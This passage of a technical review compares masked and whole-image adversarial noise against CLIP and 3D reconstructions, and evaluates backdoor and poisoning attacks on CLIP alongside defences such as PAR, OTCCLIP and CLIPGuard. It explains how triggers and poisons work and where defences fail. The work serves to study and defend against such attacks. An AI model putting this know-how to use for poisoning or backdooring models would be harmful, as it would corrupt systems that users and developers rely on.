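The gradient gives an estimate of how much the masked attacker loses. A gradient-sign step raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of $|g_i|$ over the values it can change, so the masked step keeps the share

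$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{region}}}{\Delta J_{\text{whole}}} \approx \frac{\sum_i m_i|g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

For illustration, if an object covers 30% of the pixels and accounts for 60% of the gradient sum, the masked step keeps 60% of the whole-image step's effect. The masked step's L2 size (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%, of the whole-image step's.

To match the effect of whole-image noise, the masked attacker would have to change each value inside the mask by $\epsilon/0.6$, or 1.67 times as much. The masked noise would then have 91% of the L2 size of the whole-image noise. If the object accounted for only half of the gradient sum, the masked noise would need an L2 size about 10% larger than that of the whole-image noise to have the same effect.

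In attacks that change only a few pixels, the most damaging pixels seem to lie mainly on the object. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports attacks that changed one, three or five pixels of an image. On three ImageNet classifiers, restricting the attack to the foreground lowered its success rate by 5.86% on average, while restricting it to the background lowered it by 58.04%.

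Changing the background alone can be enough to cause a misclassification when there are more pixels to change. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), PGD changed only pixels outside a box around the object. The correct class dropped out of Inception v3's top ten for all nine images tested. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes a larger test of an attack that queries the classifier instead of using its gradients. When the attack could change only pixels outside the object's box, it succeeded 90.1% to 94.7% of the time on three networks. It succeeded less often and needed more queries than an attack on the whole image.

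None of those classifiers was a CLIP-style model, but CLIP also uses the background. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used a faster variant of SAM to outline the object in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then used a diffusion model to generate a new background around it. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Background | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Average of seven CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
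| Original | 79.4% | 77.4% |
| Painted from a prompt naming the object's class | 83.7% | 81.6% |
| Textured | 62.4% | 58.9% |
| Adversarial | 34.9% | 32.9% |

Malik and colleagues optimised the adversarial backgrounds against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the backgrounds misled CLIP even though its gradients were not used to make them. The first painted background raised accuracy, which suggests that a background can also support the correct label. If an attacker alters only a couch, the living room remains as evidence for "couch", and the noise on the couch has to outweigh that evidence. But painting a new background changes an image far more than adding faint noise, so these figures do not measure how much an attacker would gain by extending M-IFGSM to the background.

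The inequality compares the best possible perturbations, which a real attack may not find. Jiang and colleagues compared the repeated gradient-sign method on whole pictures with NeRFail-S, a simple version of their attack that changes only the object. When each colour value could change by at most 8 levels, the whole-image method fooled Inception v3 on 84.5% of the attacked pictures, and NeRFail-S fooled it on 1.5%. When the limit was 32 levels, the whole-image method still fooled it on 84.5%, while NeRFail-S fooled it on 100%. A better search over the whole image would have done at least as well as NeRFail-S, because it could have used the same noise.

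### Does masking help after 3D training?

Zeybey and colleagues write that confining the noise to the object "improves attack effectiveness and preserves background integrity". The backgrounds of the photographs are preserved because the noise is added only to the object. However, the study never ran the attack without a mask, so it did not test whether confining the noise makes the attack more effective.

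The results on the photographs left little room for improvement because M-IFGSM had already reduced top-1 accuracy to zero for seven of the eight objects. The exception was the scene with two couches, where an unmasked attack would have altered both couches and probably done better.

Masking might still help when the photographs are used to train a 3D model. The best whole-image poisoning is at least as strong as the best masked poisoning, because an attacker who can alter the whole image can also choose to alter only the masked region. But M-IFGSM maximises the loss on each photograph rather than optimising for misleading renders, and the noise that works best on the photographs may not work best after reconstruction.

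In the example above, 60% of the whole-image effect comes from the object and 40% from the background. Suppose reconstruction preserves 70% of the effect of noise on the object but only 20% of the effect on the background. The whole-image attack then keeps $0.6\times0.7 + 0.4\times0.2 = 0.50$ of its original effect, while the masked attack achieves $0.6\times0.7 = 0.42$ of that same original effect. The whole-image attack is still stronger because the weakened background noise adds 0.08. At equal noise levels, the masked attack would be stronger only if the background noise interfered with the noise on the object or pushed the renders back towards the true label.

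Masking could also be more effective if it leads the attacker to put more noise on the object. M-IFGSM has no limit on the total change and can stop early once the loss is high enough. An unmasked version would reach that point sooner and leave less noise on the object. If the masked attack continues until its effect on the photograph matches that of the whole-image attack, it keeps 0.70 of that effect after reconstruction, compared with 0.50 for the whole-image attack. This advantage comes from the stopping rule and would disappear if both attacks ran for the same fixed number of steps.

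Jiang and colleagues' experiments on NeRFs come closest to a direct comparison. Two of their attacks altered the whole image. The repeated gradient-sign method added separate noise to each image, and the universal perturbation added the same noise to every image. NeRFail and NeRFail-S added noise only to the object and tied it to points on the surface, so that it moved with the object from view to view. The table gives success rates against a ViT-B/16 classifier, first on the altered images and then on renders from a NeRF trained on altered images.

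| Attack | Area altered | Attacked pictures | Pictures from other views | Renders at attacked views | Renders at other views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign | Whole picture | 99.9% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Universal perturbation | Whole picture | 100.0% | 97.3% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| NeRFail | Object | 98.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| NeRFail-S | Object | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

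The whole-image attacks lost almost all their effect during 3D training, while the object-only attacks kept most of theirs. Jiang and colleagues note that background noise makes the universal perturbation stronger than NeRFail on ordinary pictures, but this advantage did not carry over to the renders.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the object-only attacks also kept their noise consistent across views. The universal perturbation shows how much that consistency could matter. It fooled the classifier on almost every ordinary picture, including those from other views, but its noise, like the shared noise of Ergezer and colleagues, was fixed to the image frame rather than the object's surface. The synthetic objects also had empty backgrounds, so background noise had no surface to attach to. In a photograph of a couch in a room, the walls and floor could hold some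 of that noise.

M-IFGSM confines noise to the object but computes it separately for each view, a combination that Jiang and colleagues did not test. It kept much of its effect at the training positions, where the whole-image gradient-sign method nearly failed, but the mask is only one possible reason. Jiang and colleagues used NeRFs, a classifier trained on eight known objects and a noise limit of 32 levels, whereas Zeybey and colleagues used 3DGS, zero-shot CLIP and no noise limit. A fair test would compare object-only and whole-image noise on the same scenes at the same limit, once with separate noise for each view and once with noise shared across views.

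The mask may matter more when the scene changes after the attack. If someone cuts the poisoned object out of the 3D model and places it in another scene, only the noise on its surface goes with it. The object also stays in view when a camera moves around it, while the background changes. Neither group tested a poisoned object in a new scene.

### Damage to the reconstruction

Zeybey and colleagues also hoped that using a mask would avoid damaging the reconstruction. They did not measure image quality with or without a mask, but research on other attacks shows that whole-image noise can do serious damage.

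In *Poison-splat*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed image noise that makes 3DGS use more memory and training time. The noise raises the training pictures' total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, which leads 3DGS to add more Gaussians. With changes of at most 16 levels out of 255, a synthetic hot dog needed 1.147 million Gaussians instead of 0.185 million. Peak memory rose from 3.3 to 29.7 gigabytes, training time doubled, and rendering slowed from 443 to 69 frames per second. The effect varied widely between scenes, and a courthouse needed only 21% more Gaussians and 11% more memory.

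Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how this attack affects image quality in *DefenseSplat*. On attacked photographs from a standard set of real scenes, ordinary 3DGS reached a PSNR of 25.18 decibels with 5.91 million Gaussians. Filtering out much of the fine detail before training raised the PSNR to 27.32 decibels and reduced the number of Gaussians to 2.24 million. Squared error was about 64% higher without the filtering. They also searched for matching points in pairs of photographs and found that the attack disrupted matches in fine detail much more than in broad shapes.

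The drop in matches suggests that a mask may also help the software that works out the camera positions. That software uses matching points too, and a clean background provides many that the attack has not changed. This could matter most when the object is small.

These results make the concern of Zeybey and colleagues plausible but do not show how much damage their method would have done without a mask. Lu and colleagues optimised their noise for roughness, using a stand-in 3D model to keep it consistent across views. When they maximised roughness in each picture separately, the victim's model ended up with fewer Gaussians than under the full attack, because conflicting textures made fine detail hard to reconstruct. An unmasked M-IFGSM would also create conflicting noise, so it might blur a scene more than it increased the computation needed to build it.

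Limiting the number of Gaussians is a poor remedy. Lu and colleagues found that it also removed genuine detail, because 3DGS cannot separate poisoned texture from real fine texture. If the noise were masked to the object, the victim would still have this problem there, but the background would not need extra Gaussians to fit false texture.

Whole-image changes can be coarse. Nie and colleagues tested their defence for CLIP, which relies on a smoothed version of the picture, against two unusual attacks. The defended model scored 57.3% against an adversarial 32×32-pixel patch in the corner, but only 3.7% against an attack that adjusted the colours of the whole picture, because smoothing leaves the colour change in place. A similar colour shift might also pass through the coarse first stage of 3DGS, and it would cause little conflict between views if the attacker applied the same shift to every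 photograph. Nie and colleagues did not test this on a 3D model.

### Visibility and effort in the reconstruction route

At the same per-pixel limit, masked noise alters less of the picture than whole-image noise, but it isn't necessarily harder to notice. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that people pay more attention to the foreground, so an attacker should consider whether a change looks suspicious as well as whether it is visible. By this reasoning, noise on a background wall is less of a problem for the attacker than the same noise on an apple in the foreground. The black-box attack restricted to pixels outside the object also caused less measured distortion than the version that could change the whole picture.

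Masked noise stops exactly at an object's outline, and that edge could also reveal the attack because camera noise normally covers the whole photograph. Zeybey and colleagues did not test whether people notice the noise or its edge.

Masking also takes more work than a whole-image attack, because the attacker has to segment every photograph, choose the right object and check that the masks agree. It doesn't save any gradient computation, because M-IFGSM computes gradients for the whole picture and then discards those outside the object. Making the noise consistent across views takes much more effort than drawing a mask, since Jiang et al. and Lu et al. both needed a 3D model of the scene to do it.

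### Memorised pictures and reusable triggers

Carlini and Terzis needed only a few poisoned training pairs to make CLIP memorise one falsely captioned picture. A patch backdoor took hundreds, but an attacker can reuse the patch on any number of new pictures.

A trigger doesn't have to be a patch. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports results for CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions with several kinds of trigger, four of which alter the whole image:

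| Trigger | Change to the picture | Poisoned share | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Small pattern in one place | 0.01% | 96.9% | 29.9% |
| Blend | Second image mixed in faintly | 0.1% | 98.3% | 30.0% |
| SIG | Faint waves across the picture | 0.1% | 97.9% | 29.5% |
| Nashville | Photo filter | 0.1% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.1% | 35.8% | 28.0% |

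Whole-image triggers can therefore be as reusable as patches. The patch worked with a tenth as much poisoned data, but the table doesn't show how the two kinds compare at equal poisoning rates. Results also varied widely among the whole-image triggers, with a slight warp much harder for CLIP to learn than a blended image.

Clean accuracy was similar in every row, so covering the whole image didn't noticeably harm the model's ordinary performance, unlike the noise in unlearnable examples.

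When the model is in use, an attacker could in principle print a patch and stick it on an object in front of the camera. A whole-image trigger, such as a blended second image or a particular filter, normally requires access to the image file. However, cropping can remove a patch completely, while every crop of a blended or filtered image keeps some of the trigger.

A person looking at the training pictures may spot a patch more easily than a faint blend, but automatic detectors in this study did worse on the patch. The best detector scored 93.9 out of 100 on the patch and 99.9 on the whole-image triggers, Blend and SIG. Those triggers appeared in ten times as many training pictures, which may have affected the scores. With either kind of trigger, a person could also notice that the captions don't match the pictures. That mismatch is the only clue when a false caption is attached to an otherwise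 unaltered picture.

### How whole-image noise can act through the background

Research on image generators has examined more closely which part of a poisoned picture causes the harm. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new word for an object from a handful of photographs. It trains only the vector for that word, not the generator's weights. To prevent this, people can add faint noise to their photographs before publishing them.

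Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied six kinds of such noise, each limited to 16 levels out of 256. They attribute its spread over the whole picture to the attack's objective and the noise limit. The objective adds up errors from every location without favouring the object. The limit applies to each value separately, so adding noise to the background doesn't reduce the amount allowed on the object. The attack therefore tends to push values everywhere towards the limit.

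They then tracked the training loss inside and outside the object. With clean photographs, training reduced the loss mainly on the object rather than the background, which differed from picture to picture. With three of the poisons, the loss fell by the same proportion in both areas. The new word was encoding information from the noisy background as well as the object.

To counter this, Styborski and colleagues outlined the object with SAM and counted only the loss inside the mask:

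$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\big(\hat{n}_w(z_t) - n\big)\odot M\Big\|^2$$

Here $w$ is the vector for the new word, $z_t$ is a compressed version of the photograph with random noise $n$ mixed in, and $\hat{n}_w$ is the generator's prediction of that noise. The mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The generator still receives the whole photograph, but prediction errors in the background no longer change $w$.

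They used image vectors from the vision model DINOv2 to measure how closely the generated pictures resembled clean photographs of the object. The table gives the average similarity for ten objects, with five photographs of each.

| What the mask covers | Clean photographs | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Loss | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Input picture | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Input picture and loss | 0.42 | 0.29 |
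| Compressed, noisy picture | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Masking the loss doubled the similarity on poisoned data and recovered about two thirds of the similarity lost to poisoning. It barely changed the result on clean data, so the gain comes mainly from blocking the poison. On a second, larger dataset, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.36. Much of the harm therefore came from training the new word on the image area outside the object.

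The noise on the object also mattered. When the loss was masked, the generator tended to learn the right shape but the wrong colour or texture. Adding JPEG compression, which weakens fine noise, raised the average on the second dataset to 0.45, close to the 0.46 for clean photographs with no defence.

Noise confined to the object would avoid the masked loss entirely, but it could no longer affect training through the background. Styborski and colleagues did not test such noise, so their results don't show whether it would be stronger than whole-image noise against an undefended generator.

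The masked loss doesn't transfer directly to CLIP, because CLIP's contrastive loss compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the caption. A generator's loss has a separate value for each location, so training can ignore some locations. The nearest equivalent for CLIP would be to blank out the background before encoding the picture. In textual inversion, this recovered less than the masked loss did and lowered the score on clean photographs from 0.44 to 0.38. CLIP could lose even more, because many captions describe the background as well as the object.

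## Finding and removing poisoned regions

When an attack goes through CLIP's training data, a defender can act during training, after it, or when someone submits a picture for classification. Removing a backdoor from CLIP doesn't stop an attack through the 3D reconstruction, because that attack doesn't change CLIP's weights. The defender has to work on the photographs, the 3D model or its renders instead.

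Most tests of these defences measure the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean pictures, but few measure how often a defence wrongly flags a clean one. A low success rate doesn't mean that the defence has restored the correct label. If the attacker wanted "banana" and the defended model labels a dog as a cat, the attack counts as a failure even though the label is still wrong.

### During training

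Zhang and colleagues designed localized cropping to stop their own attack, CorruptEncoder, which works when one random crop of an image shows a pasted object and the other shows the trigger. Their defense takes the first crop as usual, enlarges the cropped area by a fraction $\delta$, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged area. The two crops then show nearly the same part of the image, so training rarely matches the object with the trigger.

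With $\delta = 0.2$, the attack's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, close to the 0.4% measured on an unpoisoned encoder. This setting also reduced an unpoisoned encoder's accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2%. The table shows how the choice of $\delta$ affected poisoned encoders.

| $\delta$ | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropping | 89.9% | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 55.7% |
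| 0.2 | 0.9% | 56.3% |
| 0.3 | 17.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

Accuracy recovers only as the attack becomes effective again. This is probably because an encoder learns a lot from matching distant parts of a picture, such as a dog's head and tail, and the attack relies on the same matching.

A defender with many clean pictures can do better. Zhang and colleagues also tested CompRess, which uses clean pictures to transfer to a new encoder what a poisoned one has learned. With a clean set a fifth the size of the original training set, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 58.7%. With a set a twentieth the size, accuracy fell to 49.4%.

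All these encoders learned from images without captions. In CLIP's training, the caption links the trigger to the target class, so localized cropping should do little against a patch backdoor in CLIP, but the group did not test this.

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses captions to decide which parts of a picture CLIP should learn from. Before training, the language model Vicuna lists 25 visual features that could go with each caption or object category. For a dog in a park, these might include paws, fur and trees. The program keeps the five that best match the picture.

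Training then includes a penalty for paying attention to image patches that match none of the features. It also gives less weight to image-caption pairs that match their features poorly. In simplified form, the weighted contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\big(\log p_i + \log q_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the listed caption for picture $i$, $q_i$ is the probability of the listed picture for caption $i$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the picture's patches match the features. Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard to a photograph of a dog and gives it a caption about a boat. Vicuna lists sails, a propeller and water. Neither the dog nor the checkerboard looks like any of these, so $\lambda_i$ is small and the pair has little influence on training.

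Ishmam and Thomas poisoned 0.01% of the captioned photographs in COCO and tested 100 pictures with each trigger. The table shows the share of those pictures for which a caption about the attacker's target appeared among the first ten results.

| Defence | 16×16 patch | Faint noise (BPP) | Slight warp (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.9% | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Attention penalty alone | 6.0% | 36.2% | 7.2% |
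| Attention penalty and pair weights | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

The attention penalty worked much better on the patch than on the faint noise. A model can ignore a checkerboard in a corner, but faint noise covers the same image regions as a dog's paws and fur. The pair weights don't depend on where the trigger is, which may explain why they helped so much with the noise. The warp results on COCO fit this explanation less well, but on Flickr30k both the noise and the warp survived the attention penalty more often than the patch did.

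The defence had little effect on ordinary retrieval. The defended model trained on patch-poisoned data found a correct caption among the first ten for 79.5% of pictures, compared with 80.6% for a clean model without the defence. However, the models were trained on small datasets, and Ishmam and Thomas did not test zero-shot classification. They also note that the method may not suit charts or abstract text, and that an attacker could use the caption to attack the language model. The defence could also miss poisoned pictures with true captions, as in CBV, since their features would describe the picture correctly and the pair would keep a high weight.

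Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, break the false pairs apart. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares each training picture with a pool of 10,000 captions from recent batches and replaces its caption with the best match. It compares parts of the picture with individual words, using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another:

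$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\;\; \sum_u T_{uv}=q_v,\;\; T_{uv}\ge 0$$

$C_{uv}$ is 1 minus the similarity between image part $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is how much weight the plan moves between them. The totals $k_u$ for each part and $q_v$ for each word are fixed, so every part and every word contributes to the result. OTCCLIP adds a term that makes the calculation faster but slightly less exact.

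For example, suppose a picture has two parts, a dog and some grass, and its caption has two words, "dog" and "park". Each part and each word has a weight of one half. The cost is 0.1 for matching the dog with "dog", 0.2 for matching the grass with "park", and at least 0.7 for either of the other two combinations. The plan with the lowest total cost uses the first two matches, for a total of $0.5\times0.1 + 0.5\times0.2 = 0.15$. If every part-word cost for a caption about bananas is 0.8, the total cost for that caption is also 0.8, so the picture receives the caption about the dog.

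The fixed totals also limit a trigger's influence. A small patch can outweigh everything else in CLIP's single image vector. But if the comparison divides the picture into 49 equally weighted parts and the patch occupies one, the patch can account for only 1/49 of the total. The limit is less strict in a real encoder, because each part's vector also contains information from its surroundings.

On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, OTCCLIP reduced the success rate of a backdoor using a patch from 93.25% to zero, and of one using a faintly blended image from 99.3% to 0.3%. False captions on single pictures succeeded 93.75% of the time without the defence and never with it. The highest success rate with the defence was 6.25%, for the single-picture attack on COCO. The single-picture rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 targets per test. If so, zero successes are compatible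 with a true rate of up to about 21%.

The small number of targets also makes it hard to attribute the method's success to optimal transport itself. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues replaced it with ordinary CLIP similarity, the single-picture attack succeeded on two targets (12.5%) instead of none. The full method did not reduce zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which was 10.5%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary CLIP training.

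The method requires a lot of computation. Each picture needs 10,000 transport calculations, so one pass through 400 million pairs would need four trillion. The method also requires training CLIP from scratch, so someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot use it.

### After training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2026), in *Perturb and Recover*, fine-tune a model that may contain a backdoor, without trying to find the trigger. Their method, PAR, moves the model's image and text vectors away from their original values while preserving the match between clean pictures and captions. Let $\phi_P$ be the image encoder before cleaning and $\phi$ the encoder during cleaning. The average squared distance between their outputs for a batch of clean pictures is

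$$S_\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(x_i)-\phi_P(x_i)\|^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi_P(x_i)\big)$$

With $S_\psi$ defined in the same way for the text encoder, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PAR}} = L_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi\le\tau]\,S_\phi + \mathbb{1}[S_\psi\le\tau]\,S_\psi\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the distance is at or below the threshold $\tau$ and 0 when it is above. Training therefore pushes the new vectors away from the old ones until the distance exceeds $\tau$, then focuses on the ordinary CLIP loss. At the chosen threshold of 2.15, the average cosine similarity between old and new vectors is about −0.08, which corresponds to an angle slightly over 90 degrees.

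Large distances do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If training rotated all image and text vectors together, $S_\phi$ and $S_\psi$ could be large while every similarity between a picture and a caption stayed the same, including those the backdoor created. The evidence that PAR works therefore comes from experiments.

Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP models by fine-tuning them on image-caption pairs, 0.5% of which had a trigger and a banana caption. They then cleaned the models with 250,000 other pairs. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures with the trigger that the models labelled "banana".

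| Trigger | ResNet-50: before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Faint stripes over the picture | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| "Watermarked" in red text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
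| BadCLIP's optimised patch | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP in every row, but a striped patch still worked about half the time after PAR. The same kind of pattern almost stopped working when the attacker spread it over the whole image. Area may not be the only reason for this difference, because the patch was at full strength while the full-image stripes had a weight of 3% in the blended image.

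CleanCLIP fine-tunes on heavily distorted copies of each picture. It probably handles stripes poorly because, as Singh and colleagues suggest, these distortions resemble random noise but not stripes. When they added stripes to the distortions, CleanCLIP removed a backdoor with faint stripes but still failed on the text.

In Liang and colleagues' own test, BadCLIP's patch still worked far more often after CleanCLIP (89.6%), perhaps partly because they used 100,000 clean pairs rather than 250,000.

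On the model with the striped patch, PAR reduced ViT-B/32's clean accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. A user who cannot tell whether a model is poisoned would have to accept a similar loss to use PAR as a precaution. The 250,000 clean pairs are only 1/1,600 of CLIP's original training data, but somebody still has to check them. Singh and colleagues therefore tried 500,000 computer-generated pictures with captions. The striped-patch attack then succeeded only 3.7% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%.

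In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) look for the backdoor before fine-tuning. They compare the poisoned CLIP's labels with those of FastSAM, a segmentation model related to Segment Anything but faster. In their experiments, the attacker's label was "umbrella".

The comparison begins with a list $L$ of the objects that CLIP considers most likely, such as umbrella, boat and river. FastSAM searches the picture for each name and returns a list $S$ of those it can find, with a box around each. CLIP then labels the contents of each box separately, which gives a third list, $R$. The suspicious labels are

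$$P = (L \setminus S)\setminus R$$

where the backslash removes the items in the second list from the first. With a patch in the sky above a boat, CLIP puts "umbrella" on the first list, FastSAM finds no umbrella, and the crop around the boat leaves the patch out. Only "umbrella" remains. The formula identifies the attacker's label, not the patch's exact outline.

The formula fails if one of the boxes contains the patch, because CLIP will label that crop "umbrella" too and the last subtraction will remove "umbrella" from the suspected labels. The paper's text describes something closer to the opposite rule for this step, keeping labels that match a region, so a reader would have to check the published code to learn which version produced the results.

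The method detected 87.4% to 90.1% of pictures with the trigger. Hossain and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when filtering training data. Suppose a dataset of 3 million pictures contains 1,500 with a trigger, as theirs did, and the method catches 88% of them but also flags 1% of clean pictures. It would flag about 1,320 poisoned pictures and 30,000 clean ones, so about 4% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

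False alarms do less harm in the way the group used the method, which was to count the labels the backdoor had affected and give those labels a larger share of a clean fine-tuning set. On the poisoned version of OpenAI's CLIP, this reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 13.87% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 58.2%. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate to 17.0%, with clean accuracy of 57.0%. Since the new method uses CleanCLIP's fine-tuning settings, choosing the data by label seems to have added only a modest improvement.

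The tests covered one trigger that is hard to see, WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 94.17% to 12.30%, but the paper doesn't report a separate detection rate for it and leaves invisible triggers to future work.

### When the model is in use

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, a system that repairs each incoming picture and leaves the poisoned model as it is. CLIPGuard needs CLIP's image vectors but not its weights or training data, so it would not work with a service that returned only labels.

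CLIPGuard starts by dividing the picture into a grid, usually 8×8, and masking one cell at a time. If $e_0$ is the vector of the original picture and $e_i$ the vector with cell $i$ masked, the shift is

$$\Delta_i = \|e_i - e_0\|_2$$

A large shift means the cell strongly influences CLIP's output. Segment Anything then outlines whatever lies in the cells whose shift exceeds a threshold, to produce candidate regions.

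For each candidate $s$, the system fills in the region to make a new picture $\hat{x}_s$. It measures how far the vector moves and how much the similarity falls, on average, with the $k$ labels that CLIP had ranked highest:

$$\text{Score}(s) = \alpha\,\|f(\hat{x}_s)-e_0\|_2 + \beta\,\frac1k\sum_{t}\big(\text{Sim}(x,t)-\text{Sim}(\hat{x}_s,t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $x$ is the original picture, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two measurements. If the score exceeds a second threshold, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version. Stable Diffusion paints a plausible background for high-resolution pictures, while a simpler program blends in colours from neighbouring pixels for small ones. CLIPGuard also stores the vectors of removed regions so that it can recognise a repeated trigger more quickly.

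Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on data in which 10% of the images contained a trigger. On STL-10, a set of small images in ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four kinds of trigger from 98.4% to 3.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 84.0%.

The reported results don't include detection or false-alarm rates, but the accuracy figures give a lower bound on the false-alarm rate. The model's weights don't change, so a clean picture can lose its correct label only if CLIPGuard repaints part of it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by six percentage points, so CLIPGuard repainted at least 6% of them. The share could be much higher, because repainting background such as a wall would usually not change the label.

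On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, processing an image took 0.95 seconds with an 8×8 grid and 8.04 seconds when Segment Anything ran on the whole image. A 4×4 grid took 0.54 seconds but let 10.9% of the attacks in that test succeed, compared with 3.1% for the 8×8 grid.

The comparison with other defences on Imagenette is unreliable and can't establish that CLIPGuard is better than PAR. For a trigger made from a printed object, the paper lists 57.6% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success without a defence, and 42.4% attack success after PAR. Singh and colleagues report exactly the same figures for a striped patch, with a different encoder and all of ImageNet. Two of the paper's tables also give different clean accuracies, 52.37% and 58.37%, for what appears to be the same CLIPGuard test.

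### Noise spread over a whole object

CLIPGuard's search suits small patches. In a 224×224 image, each cell of an 8×8 grid is 28 pixels wide, so a 16×16 patch can fit inside one cell. Masking that cell removes the entire trigger and moves the image's vector back towards its normal position.

M-IFGSM's noise covers the object, so an apple that fills 60 of CLIP's 196 patches spreads the noise over about 20 of the 64 grid cells. In the earlier example, the attack had to change the similarity gap between "apple" and the wrong label by 0.24 before it could stop early. If all 20 cells contributed equally, masking one would undo about 0.012 of that change, and the wrong label would still be far ahead. The effects of real noise don't add up so neatly, but no single cell is likely to stand out as a localized patch does.

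Cells on the apple might still pass the threshold simply because they show the apple. Cells on the main object in a clean photograph might pass too, because covering that object moves the vector and lowers its similarity with the leading label. CLIPGuard's score rises in both cases, so the score alone can't distinguish a trigger from the object CLIP is supposed to recognise.

If Segment Anything outlines the whole apple, repainting that region removes the apple along with the noise. CLIP then receives a picture of an empty table, with no apple left to classify. The usual measure could count this as a successful defence because the attacker's label is gone. A fair test would measure how often the defence restores the true label on attacked pictures.

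CLIPGuard reduced the success rate of one trigger, a faint overlay on the whole picture, from 97.3% to 6.2% on STL-10. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain why repainting only selected regions works against an overlay that covers the whole picture. Perhaps the backdoor needs most of the overlay to work. M-IFGSM's noise doesn't depend on a learned trigger, so this result is weak evidence of how well CLIPGuard would work against it.

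Comparing CLIP with a segmentation model has a similar problem. Suppose the noise makes CLIP classify the apple as a peach, and FastSAM finds no peach. The crop around the apple still contains all the noise, so CLIP may classify it as a peach again. Hossain and colleagues' formula would then remove "peach" from the list of suspected labels. Cropping and resizing might weaken the noise enough to prevent this, but nobody has tested it.

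### Defences for 3D scenes

Qiao and colleagues built DefenseSplat to stop Poison-Splat, an attack that increases the computation needed for 3D reconstruction. DefenseSplat cleans the photographs before training. It uses a wavelet transform to separate each image into a coarse version and several layers of fine detail, then filters out much of the detail. The defender needs only the photographs and does not have to know which ones an attacker has altered.

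Filtering can also remove real texture. In the original work on Poison-Splat, Lu and colleagues judged smoothing the photographs a poor defence because it reduced the quality of the reconstruction, but Qiao and colleagues' more selective filter improved quality on attacked photographs. *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) addresses the same type of attack.

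Of these methods, DefenseSplat seems the most promising against M-IFGSM. Its filter would weaken M-IFGSM's noise if that noise is mostly fine-grained, as Nie and colleagues' measurements suggest. But M-IFGSM doesn't limit the strength of the noise, so some of it might survive. An attacker who expected the filter could also use broader, more visible patterns.

DEGauss has a different purpose. The owner of a finished scene makes small changes to its Gaussians so that someone else's editing program will produce poor results. If the owner built the scene from poisoned photographs, these changes would not remove the resulting fault.

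Even for its intended purpose, DEGauss had a limited effect in one test. *GuardMarkGS* (2026), which proposes a competing method, used the program GaussianEditor to edit scenes with and without DEGauss protection. DEGauss lowered a CLIP score for how well the result matched the requested edit only from 0.2737 to 0.2711.

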